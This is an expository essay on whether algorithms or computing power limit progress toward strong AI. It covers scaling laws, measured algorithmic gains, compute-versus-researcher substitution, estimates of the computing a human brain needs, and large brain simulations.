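Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew advice for researchers from a similar history. Researchers usually plan a project as if the available computing were fixed, in which case the quickest way to get better results is to build in human knowledge. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and over a slightly longer period than a typical project, a general method that can use the extra power overtakes one that relies on human knowledge.

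He gave four examples. In chess, deep search beat programs built on human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks that learn from images replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

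Sutton's lesson is about which algorithms to choose, so it doesn't imply that algorithms are unimportant. He recommends search and learning because he thinks both keep improving as computing power grows, but people still had to invent the particular kinds that succeeded. This is why he can emphasize computing power and still call language models a dead end.

Hanson's complaint about selection applies here too. All four of Sutton's examples are successes, and he lists no general methods that received more computing and failed to improve. Hutter's AIXItl would be one, since it is extremely general but gains almost nothing from extra computing. A method has to be general and also improve substantially with extra computing.

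### What a scaling law says

Researchers measure this return with a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. For a language model, the formula usually predicts the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. If it gave probability p to the one that came next, its loss at that point is −log p. Developers average this over a large amount of text. With logarithms to base two, a model that always gave the correct word a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 2 bits.

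In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that loss falls in a regular way as developers increase the size of the network, the amount of text or the training compute, as long as the other factors do not hold it back. For training compute C the law has the form

L(C) = a × C^(−α),

where a and α are constants that researchers estimate from the training runs. Suppose α is 0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11 per cent. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 21 per cent, and a thousand times by 29 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, about a million times as much.

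This curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the slope can differ from one range to another, and that a scaling law is a description of measurements, not a theorem. The line may therefore be a poor guide beyond the measured range. Kaplan and colleagues used a pure power law, but later studies add a constant to fit the data better, according to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024). The constant is a floor on the loss that no amount of compute can get below. If the loss is 2.0 and the floor is 1.5, ten times the compute shrinks only the 0.5 above the floor, and the loss falls to about 1.95, a cut of less than 3 per cent.

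### The scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is a much stronger claim than a scaling law. Its strong form is that once researchers have a network design that works well at any size, they can reach strong AI by training ever larger versions on varied data. The pseudonymous writer Gwern set it out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable numbers, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor, and it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, although nobody had designed it to do this. The result counts against V_V's prediction that a very large network would merely memorise its training examples. Gwern also describes a weak form of the hypothesis, which he attributes to DeepMind. In this form, researchers still have to invent the parts of a mind one by one and can then enlarge each part.

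Gwern's case for the strong form starts from what a model must learn to predict text. An untrained model needs 8 bits to predict each character. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. People need about 0.7 bits. The mistakes that still separate the model from a person are rare but hard to fix. A model that guessed at random whether Janelle is "he" or "she" would lose less than 0.02 bits per character. To remove the last of these mistakes, he argues, a model would have to understand what happens to ice cream in a freezer and what each guest at a dinner party is scheming to get.

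That is a good argument that a perfect predictor of text would be intelligent, but it does not show that anyone can train one. Gwern had long doubted that anyone could, until GPT-3 changed his mind. He thought that training might need more text than exists, or that models might keep memorising facts without ever learning to reason.

Gwern also calculated the loss a larger model might reach. His formula for the loss was 2.57 × C^(−0.048), where C is compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 FLOP/s. GPT-3 took 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of about 1.73. A thousand times as much compute would lower it to about 1.24. He then asked what new abilities this would bring and answered "I don't know," adding that, as far as he knew, nobody else did either.

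Scaling laws predict how far a model's loss will fall, but not which abilities will come with the lower loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined published attempts to predict a model's scores on particular tasks from its loss. A straight-line trend fitted closely in only 39 per cent of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that as models grow, some tasks improve steadily, others level off and a few get worse. A network trained for that study forecast scores on 66 tasks to within about 2 percentage points on average, so progress is not random. But the method relies on scores that models have already achieved, so it is little help in predicting an ability that no model has yet shown.

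Sceptics have found abilities just as hard to predict. The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you* accepted that loss would keep falling, but predicted that this would make little difference and that larger models would stay relatively weak at abstract reasoning. Language models have since become very good at mathematics. This does not fully confirm the strong hypothesis, because developers also added reinforcement learning.

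Supporters of the scaling hypothesis can answer the argument from large clusters by saying that the training method is known and only a large enough run is missing. But nobody knows what loss corresponds to strong AI, so they can respond to any disappointing model by asking for a bigger cluster. The best evidence against the hypothesis would be a series of models whose loss kept falling as predicted while their abilities stopped improving.

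### The "compute theory of everything"

Some forecasters now assume in their models that computing power is important. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses "effective compute" as its main input and claims that few other factors predict AI progress as well. Effective compute is the amount of computing adjusted for improvements in software, so it counts a better algorithm as extra hardware. Its success as a predictor therefore can't show whether hardware or software sets the pace.

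Samuel Albanie (2025), who evaluates AI systems, calls Moravec's view the "Compute Theory of Everything" in his end-of-year letter, *Reflections on 2025*. As a computer-vision researcher at Oxford, he spent months designing specialised networks. He came to believe the theory after a simple system that used far more training compute did better than all of them in early 2021. In 2025 he watched senior engineers who had publicly doubted language models begin to use them in their daily work. In these examples from computer vision and programming, computing power did better than clever design, but they don't show whether it will do so everywhere. *The compute theory of everything* (2026), a blog post that quotes the letter, raises Duch's old objection that computing power is necessary but not sufficient.

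Albanie does not expect progress to plateau, because the clusters due in the next few years will be vastly larger than those of 2025. He bases this on Moravec's statement that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get access to faster hardware. But Moravec was writing about researchers whose computers had gone from 1 MIPS to a few hundred, and within months he told Hanson that the statement would not hold for a sudden, very large increase in computing power.

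## The view that algorithms and computing power depend on each other

Moravec complained in 1976 that weak machines led researchers to look for the wrong kind of method. If he was right, a shortage of computing power can cause a shortage of algorithms, and it is a mistake to ask which one is holding AI back. People who hold this view give two reasons. Some methods beat their rivals by a wide margin only in large training runs, so a researcher with a small machine has little reason to notice them. Researchers also need computing power to run the experiments that lead them to new methods.

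Algorithms and computing power don't always depend on each other. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2020 experiment on SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a complicated logical formula true. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran solvers from 2019 on a computer from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on a computer from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems. Two decades of better algorithms therefore helped about as much as two decades of better hardware, and the new algorithms worked well on the old machine. If AI were like this, anyone who found the missing algorithm could see its value on modest hardware.

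### Compute-equivalent gain

To make a similar comparison for language models, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times less training compute a new method needs to match an old one. Suppose the old method reaches some loss with compute C, and the new method reaches the same loss with

C / f(C).

The gain f(C) is the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed for the same result in a run of size C. If the old method needs 10^20 FLOP and the new one needs 10^19, the gain is 10. The gain may be 2 in a small run and 50 in a large one, so a single figure describes a method properly only if f is the same at every size.

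Ho and colleagues mostly assumed that algorithmic progress was independent of computing power. They fitted a scaling law to results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In their formula, each passing year makes a model behave as if it had a fixed percentage more adjustable numbers and training text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of about 5 to 14 months. This rate gives a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, though later papers often date the figure from 2012, when the data begin. The physical compute used in training runs grew about a million-fold over the same nine years, so Ho and colleagues concluded that computing power had contributed more than algorithms.

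Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues call their own calculation naive and report that nothing in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. They also warn that recent methods might bring little or no benefit in much smaller runs. They could not rule this out, because some formulas that let the benefit of extra size change over time fitted their data almost as well.

### Taking a transformer apart

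Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the improvements directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which they have since revised. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million adjustable numbers, about one fifty-thousandth the size of GPT-3. They then ran ablations, replacing one component with an older or simpler version, retraining the network, and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The target was a loss of 5.3 in natural logarithms, so even a very weak model could reach it by giving the correct next piece of text a probability of roughly one in 200.

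No single component gave a twofold gain. The largest gain, 87 per cent, came from changing where the network rescales its internal numbers. A better way of marking the order of words gave 44 per cent, and a newer formula for the network's individual units gave 17 per cent. The choice of schedule for reducing the size of adjustments during training made less than 5 per cent difference.

Gundlach and colleagues also compared their transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which many language researchers used before 2017. An LSTM reads text one piece at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, while a transformer can look back directly at every earlier piece. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted efficiency for the modern transformer of 21.7 times that of the LSTM, but the measured figure was only 7.9. Components work best with the others they were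 designed for, so replacing one at a time exaggerates its value. Similarly, a Model T engine would seem worse than it was if it were tested in a modern car.

They could not easily test three other advances on such small models, so they took estimates from published work: about 2 for networks that use only some of their parts on each piece of text, 3 for better training data, and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into pieces. With these included, the total gain is

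7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76.

This is about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

Part of the difference may be an error in the larger figure. Gundlach and colleagues cite the economist Parker Whitfill's argument that it could be about ten times too high, because the runs with better methods also tended to be bigger. But their main explanation is that some gains grow with scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million adjustable numbers and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a scaling law to each family. At a loss of 5.3, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. The fitted curves put this ratio at 29 for a loss of 4.4, and at about 77 for the compute budgets of 2017.

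The exponents explain why. Above a floor of 1.9, the LSTM's loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) and the transformer's in proportion to C^(−0.093). To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a transformer therefore needs compute in proportion to C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72. The gain is C divided by this, so

f(C) = k × C^0.28,

where k is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with one that had 2017-style components, the two exponents were nearly the same, so most of the later refinements seem to help small and large runs about equally.

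They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain at the 2023 budget |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between network size and amount of text | 3.7 |
| All the other changes counted | 2.6 |
| Together | about 3,360 |

Because the gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is in proportion to their logarithms. The first two changes, which both depend on scale, then account for 88 per cent of the total.

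The figure of 3,360 depends on a very long extrapolation. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token, the largest of these runs took around 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 budget is about 100,000 times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents a quarter smaller or larger, keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it. The LSTM might also scale better with better settings, since researchers have spent years learning how to enlarge transformers and hardly any time on enlarging LSTMs. The measured result, that the gap between LSTMs and transformers widens over the range tested, is much more secure than this estimate of the total gain.

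### What a small machine hides

A researcher with little computing power could easily have overlooked the transformer. At about 10^16 FLOP, its advantage over the LSTM was a factor of 7.9, and each tenfold cut in compute divides this by 1.9. If the curves hold that far down, the advantage almost disappears by 10^13 FLOP. A 1 MIPS computer of the kind AI researchers used in the 1980s would have needed about four months for such a run, counting an instruction as an operation, so someone who thought of the transformer in 1985 and tested it would have found nothing remarkable. The curves may not hold, since Gundlach and colleagues fitted them only from 10^16 FLOP upwards, but Ho and colleagues also cite evidence that older designs can be more efficient than the transformer in small runs.

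The second change in the table is a documented case of small runs misleading researchers. Developers with more compute must decide how to divide it between a larger network and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of it on the network. They thought network size should grow as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of text only as C^0.27. Two years later a team at DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla after the model they trained with it. According to later studies cited by Gundlach and colleagues, Kaplan's team got the exponents wrong partly because their networks were small. Their rule wasted little compute within the range they had tested, but it became more wasteful as runs grew.

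The argument from large clusters concludes that an algorithm is missing, which can be true but misleading. The algorithm may be missing because nobody has tested the right idea in a run large enough to reveal its value. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of methods that make small models worse and large ones better. A laboratory that screens its ideas on small models would reject such a method, and owning a huge cluster would not help unless someone tried the rejected idea in a large run.

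The dependence also makes "algorithmic progress" hard to measure. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same transformer design on ever larger budgets. The design appears to improve by about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. Much of what forecasters count as better software may therefore result from larger clusters.

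Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme version in which

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, to 1,000, leaves it at 100. In such a world people could know exactly which design leads to superintelligence and be unable to make good use of it for lack of compute. Cunningham and colleagues ask why we don't find ourselves in that position. One answer they give is that nobody short of compute has a reason to look for such a design, or the means to check it.

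But they also give a reason to doubt that algorithms must depend on scale. Developers expected ever larger clusters and may have looked for methods that suited them, which economists call directed technical change. If compute had stopped growing, the same people might have found methods that do more with small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The measurements cover only methods found while compute was growing fast, so they can't show what people would have found otherwise. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* is similarly cautious and treats past scale-dependence as only weak evidence that forecasts based on earlier algorithmic progress are wrong.

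### Can more researchers replace more computing?

The second mechanism is that researchers with more compute can run more experiments to check their ideas, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes. How much this matters depends on whether talented researchers can make progress without those experiments. Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution (σ), the percentage by which a laboratory raises its ratio of computing to researchers when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing. A high σ means that computing and researchers can easily replace each other.

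In a common formula, a laboratory with K units of computing and L researchers produces a research effort of

(½ K^r + ½ L^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ.

With one unit of each, the effort is 1. If the laboratory hires until it has 100 times as many researchers but buys no more computers, the effort rises to about 30 when σ is 2, and to just under 2 when σ is ½. In the second case, even a million times as many researchers would not raise it past 2, because they would all be waiting for the same computers. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

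This is the kind of production function that Hanson asked Moravec for in 1998. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate it from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies used much more of it per employee. From this they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes researchers and computing strong substitutes.

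They then assumed instead that a laboratory needs experiments close in size to its best models, so each experiment needs more compute as the models grow. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

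The data are too poor to show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no year-by-year figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used one third as much for research as for training, a ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, even though they want to measure the effect of changing that number. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation they fitted, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The first estimate rests on better data, but if it were correct, accounting for training compute should not have changed the answer, and it did. Some of the wages are also estimates from job advertisements, and the headcounts include staff who do no research.

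Even the one-third ratio is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research and development compute for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments and other work that did not go directly into a released model. The two sources may define training differently. But if this estimate is roughly right, a leading AI company chose to use far more compute for that work than for final training runs, which supports the view that ideas alone are not enough.

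Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive and proposes better tests. A company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Cunningham and colleagues report no published study that has run either test inside a leading laboratory.

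The same paper considers whether AI systems could find better algorithms fast enough to keep accelerating their own progress on a fixed amount of hardware. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would happen if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's staff have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Spread over roughly 16 points of progress, that is

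4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also expect the return per point to rise as models improve. A shortage of computing for experiments is one of several bottlenecks that could hold it down, along with shortages of human judgement and of data. The calculation is very rough, and a value of 9 against a threshold of 15 leaves little room for confidence either way.

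### Ideas that were cheap to find

One objection is that some of the most important ideas took very little computing to discover. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up the compute behind 36 innovations used in developing Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. The transformer, published in June 2017, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, including the trial versions in the paper, on a single machine with eight graphics chips. GPT-3's training run used nearly 8,000 times as much. Barnett calculates that researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations if they had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips.

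Barnett counts every innovation equally, and weighting them by their benefit would make the objection stronger. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move from LSTMs to transformers alone accounts for 72 per cent of the logarithmic gain. This move was among the discoveries on Barnett's list that took the least computing power.

One reply is that published experiments account for only part of the computing power that research uses. Barnett's figures leave out failed attempts, the earlier research each paper built on, and later tests of whether a method still works in larger models. He calls his totals a lower bound on what researchers used, though he says more careful researchers could probably have used less.

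Other discoveries needed a lot of compute from the start. The experiments behind the Chinchilla rule took about 10^23 FLOP, a third of the compute used for GPT-3 and about 2,600 times as much as the transformer paper used. It is hard to study how large runs behave without using that much. Nine of the 36 innovations needed hardly any operations, but several of these were ways of dividing a model among many processors. Researchers tested one of them, ZeRO, on hardware capable of 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Someone without a cluster could not have tested it properly and would have had little use for it.

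Discoveries are also becoming more expensive. Among those that used more than negligible compute, the compute used for each discovery grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. This trend does not prove that newer discoveries require more compute, because researchers with bigger machines tend to run bigger experiments whether they need to or not.

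The experiments behind the transformer also took a lot of computing power by the standards of earlier decades. They would have taken about 2,500 years at 500 MIPS, the speed Moravec gave for the computers available to AI programs in 1998. One of the largest supercomputers of that year, running at 3 million MIPS, could have done them in about five months if it had run at full speed and done nothing else. So the owner of such a machine could have discovered the transformer in 1998, but only by devoting the whole machine to an idea that nobody yet had a reason to believe in.

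## How much computing a human mind needs, and how much clusters supply

The argument from large clusters works only if existing machines could run a mind fast enough for someone to notice. A machine a billion times too slow needs 32 years for one second of thought. Whether today's clusters are fast enough depends on how much computing a mind needs, and published estimates of that differ by far more than a factor of a billion. The lowest are around 10^13 FLOP/s, and AI Impacts (2015) listed figures as high as 10^28, though it found some of them hard to believe.

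### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, explained how he arrived at 100 million MIPS. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. Moravec took the retina to process about ten images a second. A robot program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so to match the retina it would need

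1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS. He reckoned that the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^8 MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

Moravec's size ratio is rough. He described the retina as half a millimetre thick and less than a centimetre square, and even a full square centimetre of such tissue would fit only 30,000 times into the 1,500 cubic centimetres he gave for the brain. He also made a much bigger assumption, that programs could imitate the rest of the brain with as little computing, for its size, as the retina. His figure allows about 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons achieves together, but nobody had written such programs for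 most of the brain. His 10^8 MIPS is therefore the computing power needed to run a mind once somebody has found a good algorithm for it.

Anders Sandberg, who commented on Moravec's essay alongside Hanson, doubted that the retina was a fair sample. The retina is flat and highly specialised, whereas the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network. Sandberg preferred to compare numbers of neurons. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, and he concluded that Moravec's estimate might be 10 or 100 times too low. But Moravec used a ratio of 100,000, so substituting the smaller neuron ratio would lower his estimate to 10^6 or 10^7 MIPS.

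Sandberg got a higher figure in a separate calculation. He divided the cortex into roughly 10^8 columns of about a hundred neurons each and assumed that every column connects to 1 per cent of the others, which makes 10^14 links. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction, the cortex needs 10^16 instructions a second, or 10^10 MIPS, which is a hundred times Moravec's figure.

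Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than the number of neurons. He argued that two small neurons use as much of the body's resources as one twice the size, so evolution should get as much computing as it can from each cubic millimetre, however many cells that takes. He accepted that his figure could be too high or too low. The retina might do more computing for its size than other tissue because vision is so important, or less because it has to be transparent. But he saw little use in counting signals, because he thought only the final result mattered.

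Sandberg estimated how much computing the brain's own method takes, while Moravec estimated how much the best method would take. The brain may well send a great many signals to reach a result that a good program could reach in a few steps. Moravec had an example of such a program for finding edges in an image, but not for understanding a joke.

### From synapses to ion channels

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, draws on consultations with more than 30 experts and compares several methods of estimating the answer. The method Carlsmith relied on most starts from synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. If the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, then 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every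 second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

He gave less weight to scaling up from the retina or the visual cortex, partly because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does. He also considered a physical upper limit based on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations a second than that.

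Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is less than 10 per cent. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low figures.

Estimates of the computing power needed to copy a brain are much higher. Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal workings in enough detail to behave as the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated the computing power needed to run one in real time at several levels of detail.

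| What the program keeps track of | How the cost arises | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections, 1 operation, 100 times a second | 10^15 | 50 |
| Every signal of every neuron | 10^15 connections, 10 operations, 1,000 times a second | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| Electrical state along each neuron | 10^15 segments, 1,000 operations, 10,000 times a second | 10^22 | 10,000 |
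| Chemicals inside each neuron | 10^18 quantities, 1,000 operations, 10,000 times a second | 10^25 | 1,000,000 |

The factors for individual signals actually multiply to 10^19, but a tenfold difference matters little here. Most participants in the workshop behind the roadmap expected that an emulation would need to model at least the individual signals and at most the chemistry.

Much of the gap between Carlsmith's 10^15 and the roadmap's 10^18 comes from how often each synapse is updated. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives may do so once a second, a thousandth as often as one that updates every synapse every millisecond. The further increase to 10^22 comes from dividing each neuron into about 10,000 segments and calculating the currents through its ion channels, the tiny gates that let charged atoms in and out of the cell.

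A mind may not depend on all this detail. A program that emulates an old games console tracks what the processor did with each bit and ignores the currents in its transistors. Simulating those currents would take far more computing and produce the same game. Nobody knows which parts of the brain's biology one could ignore in the same way. But 10^22 and 10^25 are both above Carlsmith's energy limit, so if his reasoning is sound, the brain itself does less computing than either figure. The figures measure how much computing a digital machine would need to simulate the brain's physics and chemistry.

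Strong AI only has to do what a mind does, so the lower estimates suit it better. The higher estimates apply when people don't know which details matter and have to copy them all. Computing power can replace understanding, but this might take ten billion times as much computing power.

### What 200,000 chips could run

Nvidia's H100 chip does about 10^15 FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. According to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Elon Musk's company xAI assembled 100,000 of them in its Colossus cluster and planned to roughly double that number. A cluster of 200,000 supplies

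200,000 × 10^15 = 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

Companies have since built larger clusters with faster chips, so this is a cautious figure for 2026.

If a mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the cluster is fast enough to run 200,000 minds at once. If a mind needs 10^22 FLOP/s, the cluster could run one at a fiftieth of human speed. A three-hour exam would then take about six days, so somebody could still demonstrate strong AI within a week. Slowness becomes a good explanation for the lack of a demonstration only at around 10^25 FLOP/s, where an hour of thought would take nearly six years.

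In 1998, by Moravec's estimate, the largest supercomputers were fast enough for a demonstration. But if a mind needs 10^18 FLOP/s, they would have taken nearly forty years to simulate an hour of thought. Anyone who believed the higher figure had no reason to conclude from the lack of a slow mind that an algorithm was missing. The argument has become stronger as clusters have grown, at least for running a finished mind as opposed to training one.

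### Memory and the traffic between chips

Carlsmith's estimates assume the computer has enough memory and moves data quickly enough. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 200,000 of them have 16,000 terabytes. The roadmap's figures lead to very different conclusions for speed and memory.

| Level of detail | Minds the cluster is fast enough for | Minds that fit in its memory |
|---|---|---|
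| Groups of neurons | 200,000 | 320 |
| Every signal | 200 | 2 |
| Electrical state | 1/50 | 1 |
| Chemicals | 1/50,000 | 0 |

Copies of the same mind could share whatever never changes, so more of them might fit on the cluster. But once they learned different things, each would need its own record of what it had learned. Simulating a single mind at the level of chemistry takes more than 60 times the cluster's memory.

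The same problem appears with much smaller brains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of a mouse brain needs about 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips is fast enough, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory.

Moravec did not expect memory to be a problem. Throughout the history of computing, he wrote, machines had had about one byte of memory for each instruction they could run per second, and he thought the brain had the same ratio. Speed has since grown much faster than memory. Japan's Earth Simulator did 41 trillion operations a second in 2004 and had 10 terabytes of memory. The American supercomputer El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast but has 540 times as much memory. It does more than 300 operations a second for each byte of memory.

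A program can sometimes use extra computing to save memory. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain, and simulating one second of activity took 50 days. Carlsmith notes that Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the connections, so his program recomputed them at every step. This was possible because a formula generated the connections. Nobody has such a formula for the connections a person forms through learning and experience.

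Moving data can be harder than storing it. To measure how fast a machine moves data, computer scientists have it explore a huge network of points and links, and count the links it follows each second, or traversed edges per second (TEPS). Following a link takes little arithmetic, but the machine has to keep fetching data from unpredictable places. A signal crossing a synapse is similar to a machine following a link, and AI Impacts estimated that the brain performs 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. Computers do roughly 500 arithmetic operations for each link they can follow. If the brain has a similar ratio, which AI Impacts did not investigate, it would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

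Japan's Fugaku supercomputer shows how much the choice of measure matters. It runs at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, enough for 400 minds at 10^15 FLOP/s each. But it scored only about 10^14 TEPS in 2020, which is equivalent to between a sixth of a brain and five and a half brains. The TEPS test may understate what Fugaku could do, because the test's links run all over the machine, while most connections in a brain are short. A carefully written program could keep much of the traffic within individual chips.

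### Slow brains on real machines

Researchers have come closest to testing the argument directly by running very slow simulations of brains. In 2013 a Japanese and German team used the K computer in Kobe to simulate 1.73 billion neurons, about 2 per cent of the number in a human brain, with 10.4 trillion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes. The team was testing its software and the machine, so it connected the neurons at random, and the network could not see, remember or decide anything.

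At the roadmap's figure of ten operations per synapse per millisecond, this network needed about 10^17 FLOP/s, and the K computer could do about 10^16. The simulation should therefore have run about ten times slower than real time, but it ran 2,400 times slower. The estimate is rough, but the difference suggests that the processors spent most of their time fetching data and waiting for one another, as Moravec's did in 1992. A 2014 study identified the connections between processors as a main bottleneck in such simulations.

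In later work published in 2021, Yamazaki and colleagues used the K computer to model the cerebellum, which coordinates movement and has most of the brain's neurons but relatively few of its synapses. The model had 68 billion neurons and ran 578 times slower than real time. The team based the model's cell density and connection pattern on anatomy, and tested it on the reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene. The simulated cells fired at rates that biologists have measured in animals. The model reproduced only this one reflex, and its exact wiring still came from statistical rules.

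The Digital Twin Brain, by Lu and colleagues, has 86 billion neurons, as many as a person, and 47.8 trillion synapses. On 14,012 graphics chips it ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. At that speed, a working simulated mind would take eight to fifteen days to finish a three-hour exam. Lu and colleagues adjusted the model to match brain scans of people looking at pictures. Its activity across the cortex had a correlation of 0.75 with the scans, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model also predicted moderately well how strongly people said they felt about the pictures.

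But the scans divide the brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide, each with hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. They show roughly how strongly one cube connects to another but not which neurons connect, so the program set the individual connections at random to match those strengths. Whatever the volunteers knew about the world lay in details the scans could not pick up, so the model could not contain it.

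Recent projects have made brain simulations larger or more detailed. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a whole-brain simulator on the LineShine supercomputer for 100 trillion synapses, the low end of estimates for the human brain. It cites a simulation of a mouse's entire cortex on Fugaku, with 9 million biophysically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. Setting up such a network across many chips is itself a research problem, which *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) addresses. Still, nobody has a complete map of the synapses in a mouse or human brain, and a faster computer can't provide one.

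### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Researchers published a map of its wiring in 1986, after about 15 years of tracing neurons through photographs of thin slices. There has long been enough computing power to simulate this animal. Even a model with 100 segments per neuron and 1,000 operations per segment every millisecond needs only about 3 × 10^10 FLOP/s, which an ordinary laptop can supply. Nobody has yet built a complete digital worm, which suggests that a wiring map and a fast computer are not enough.

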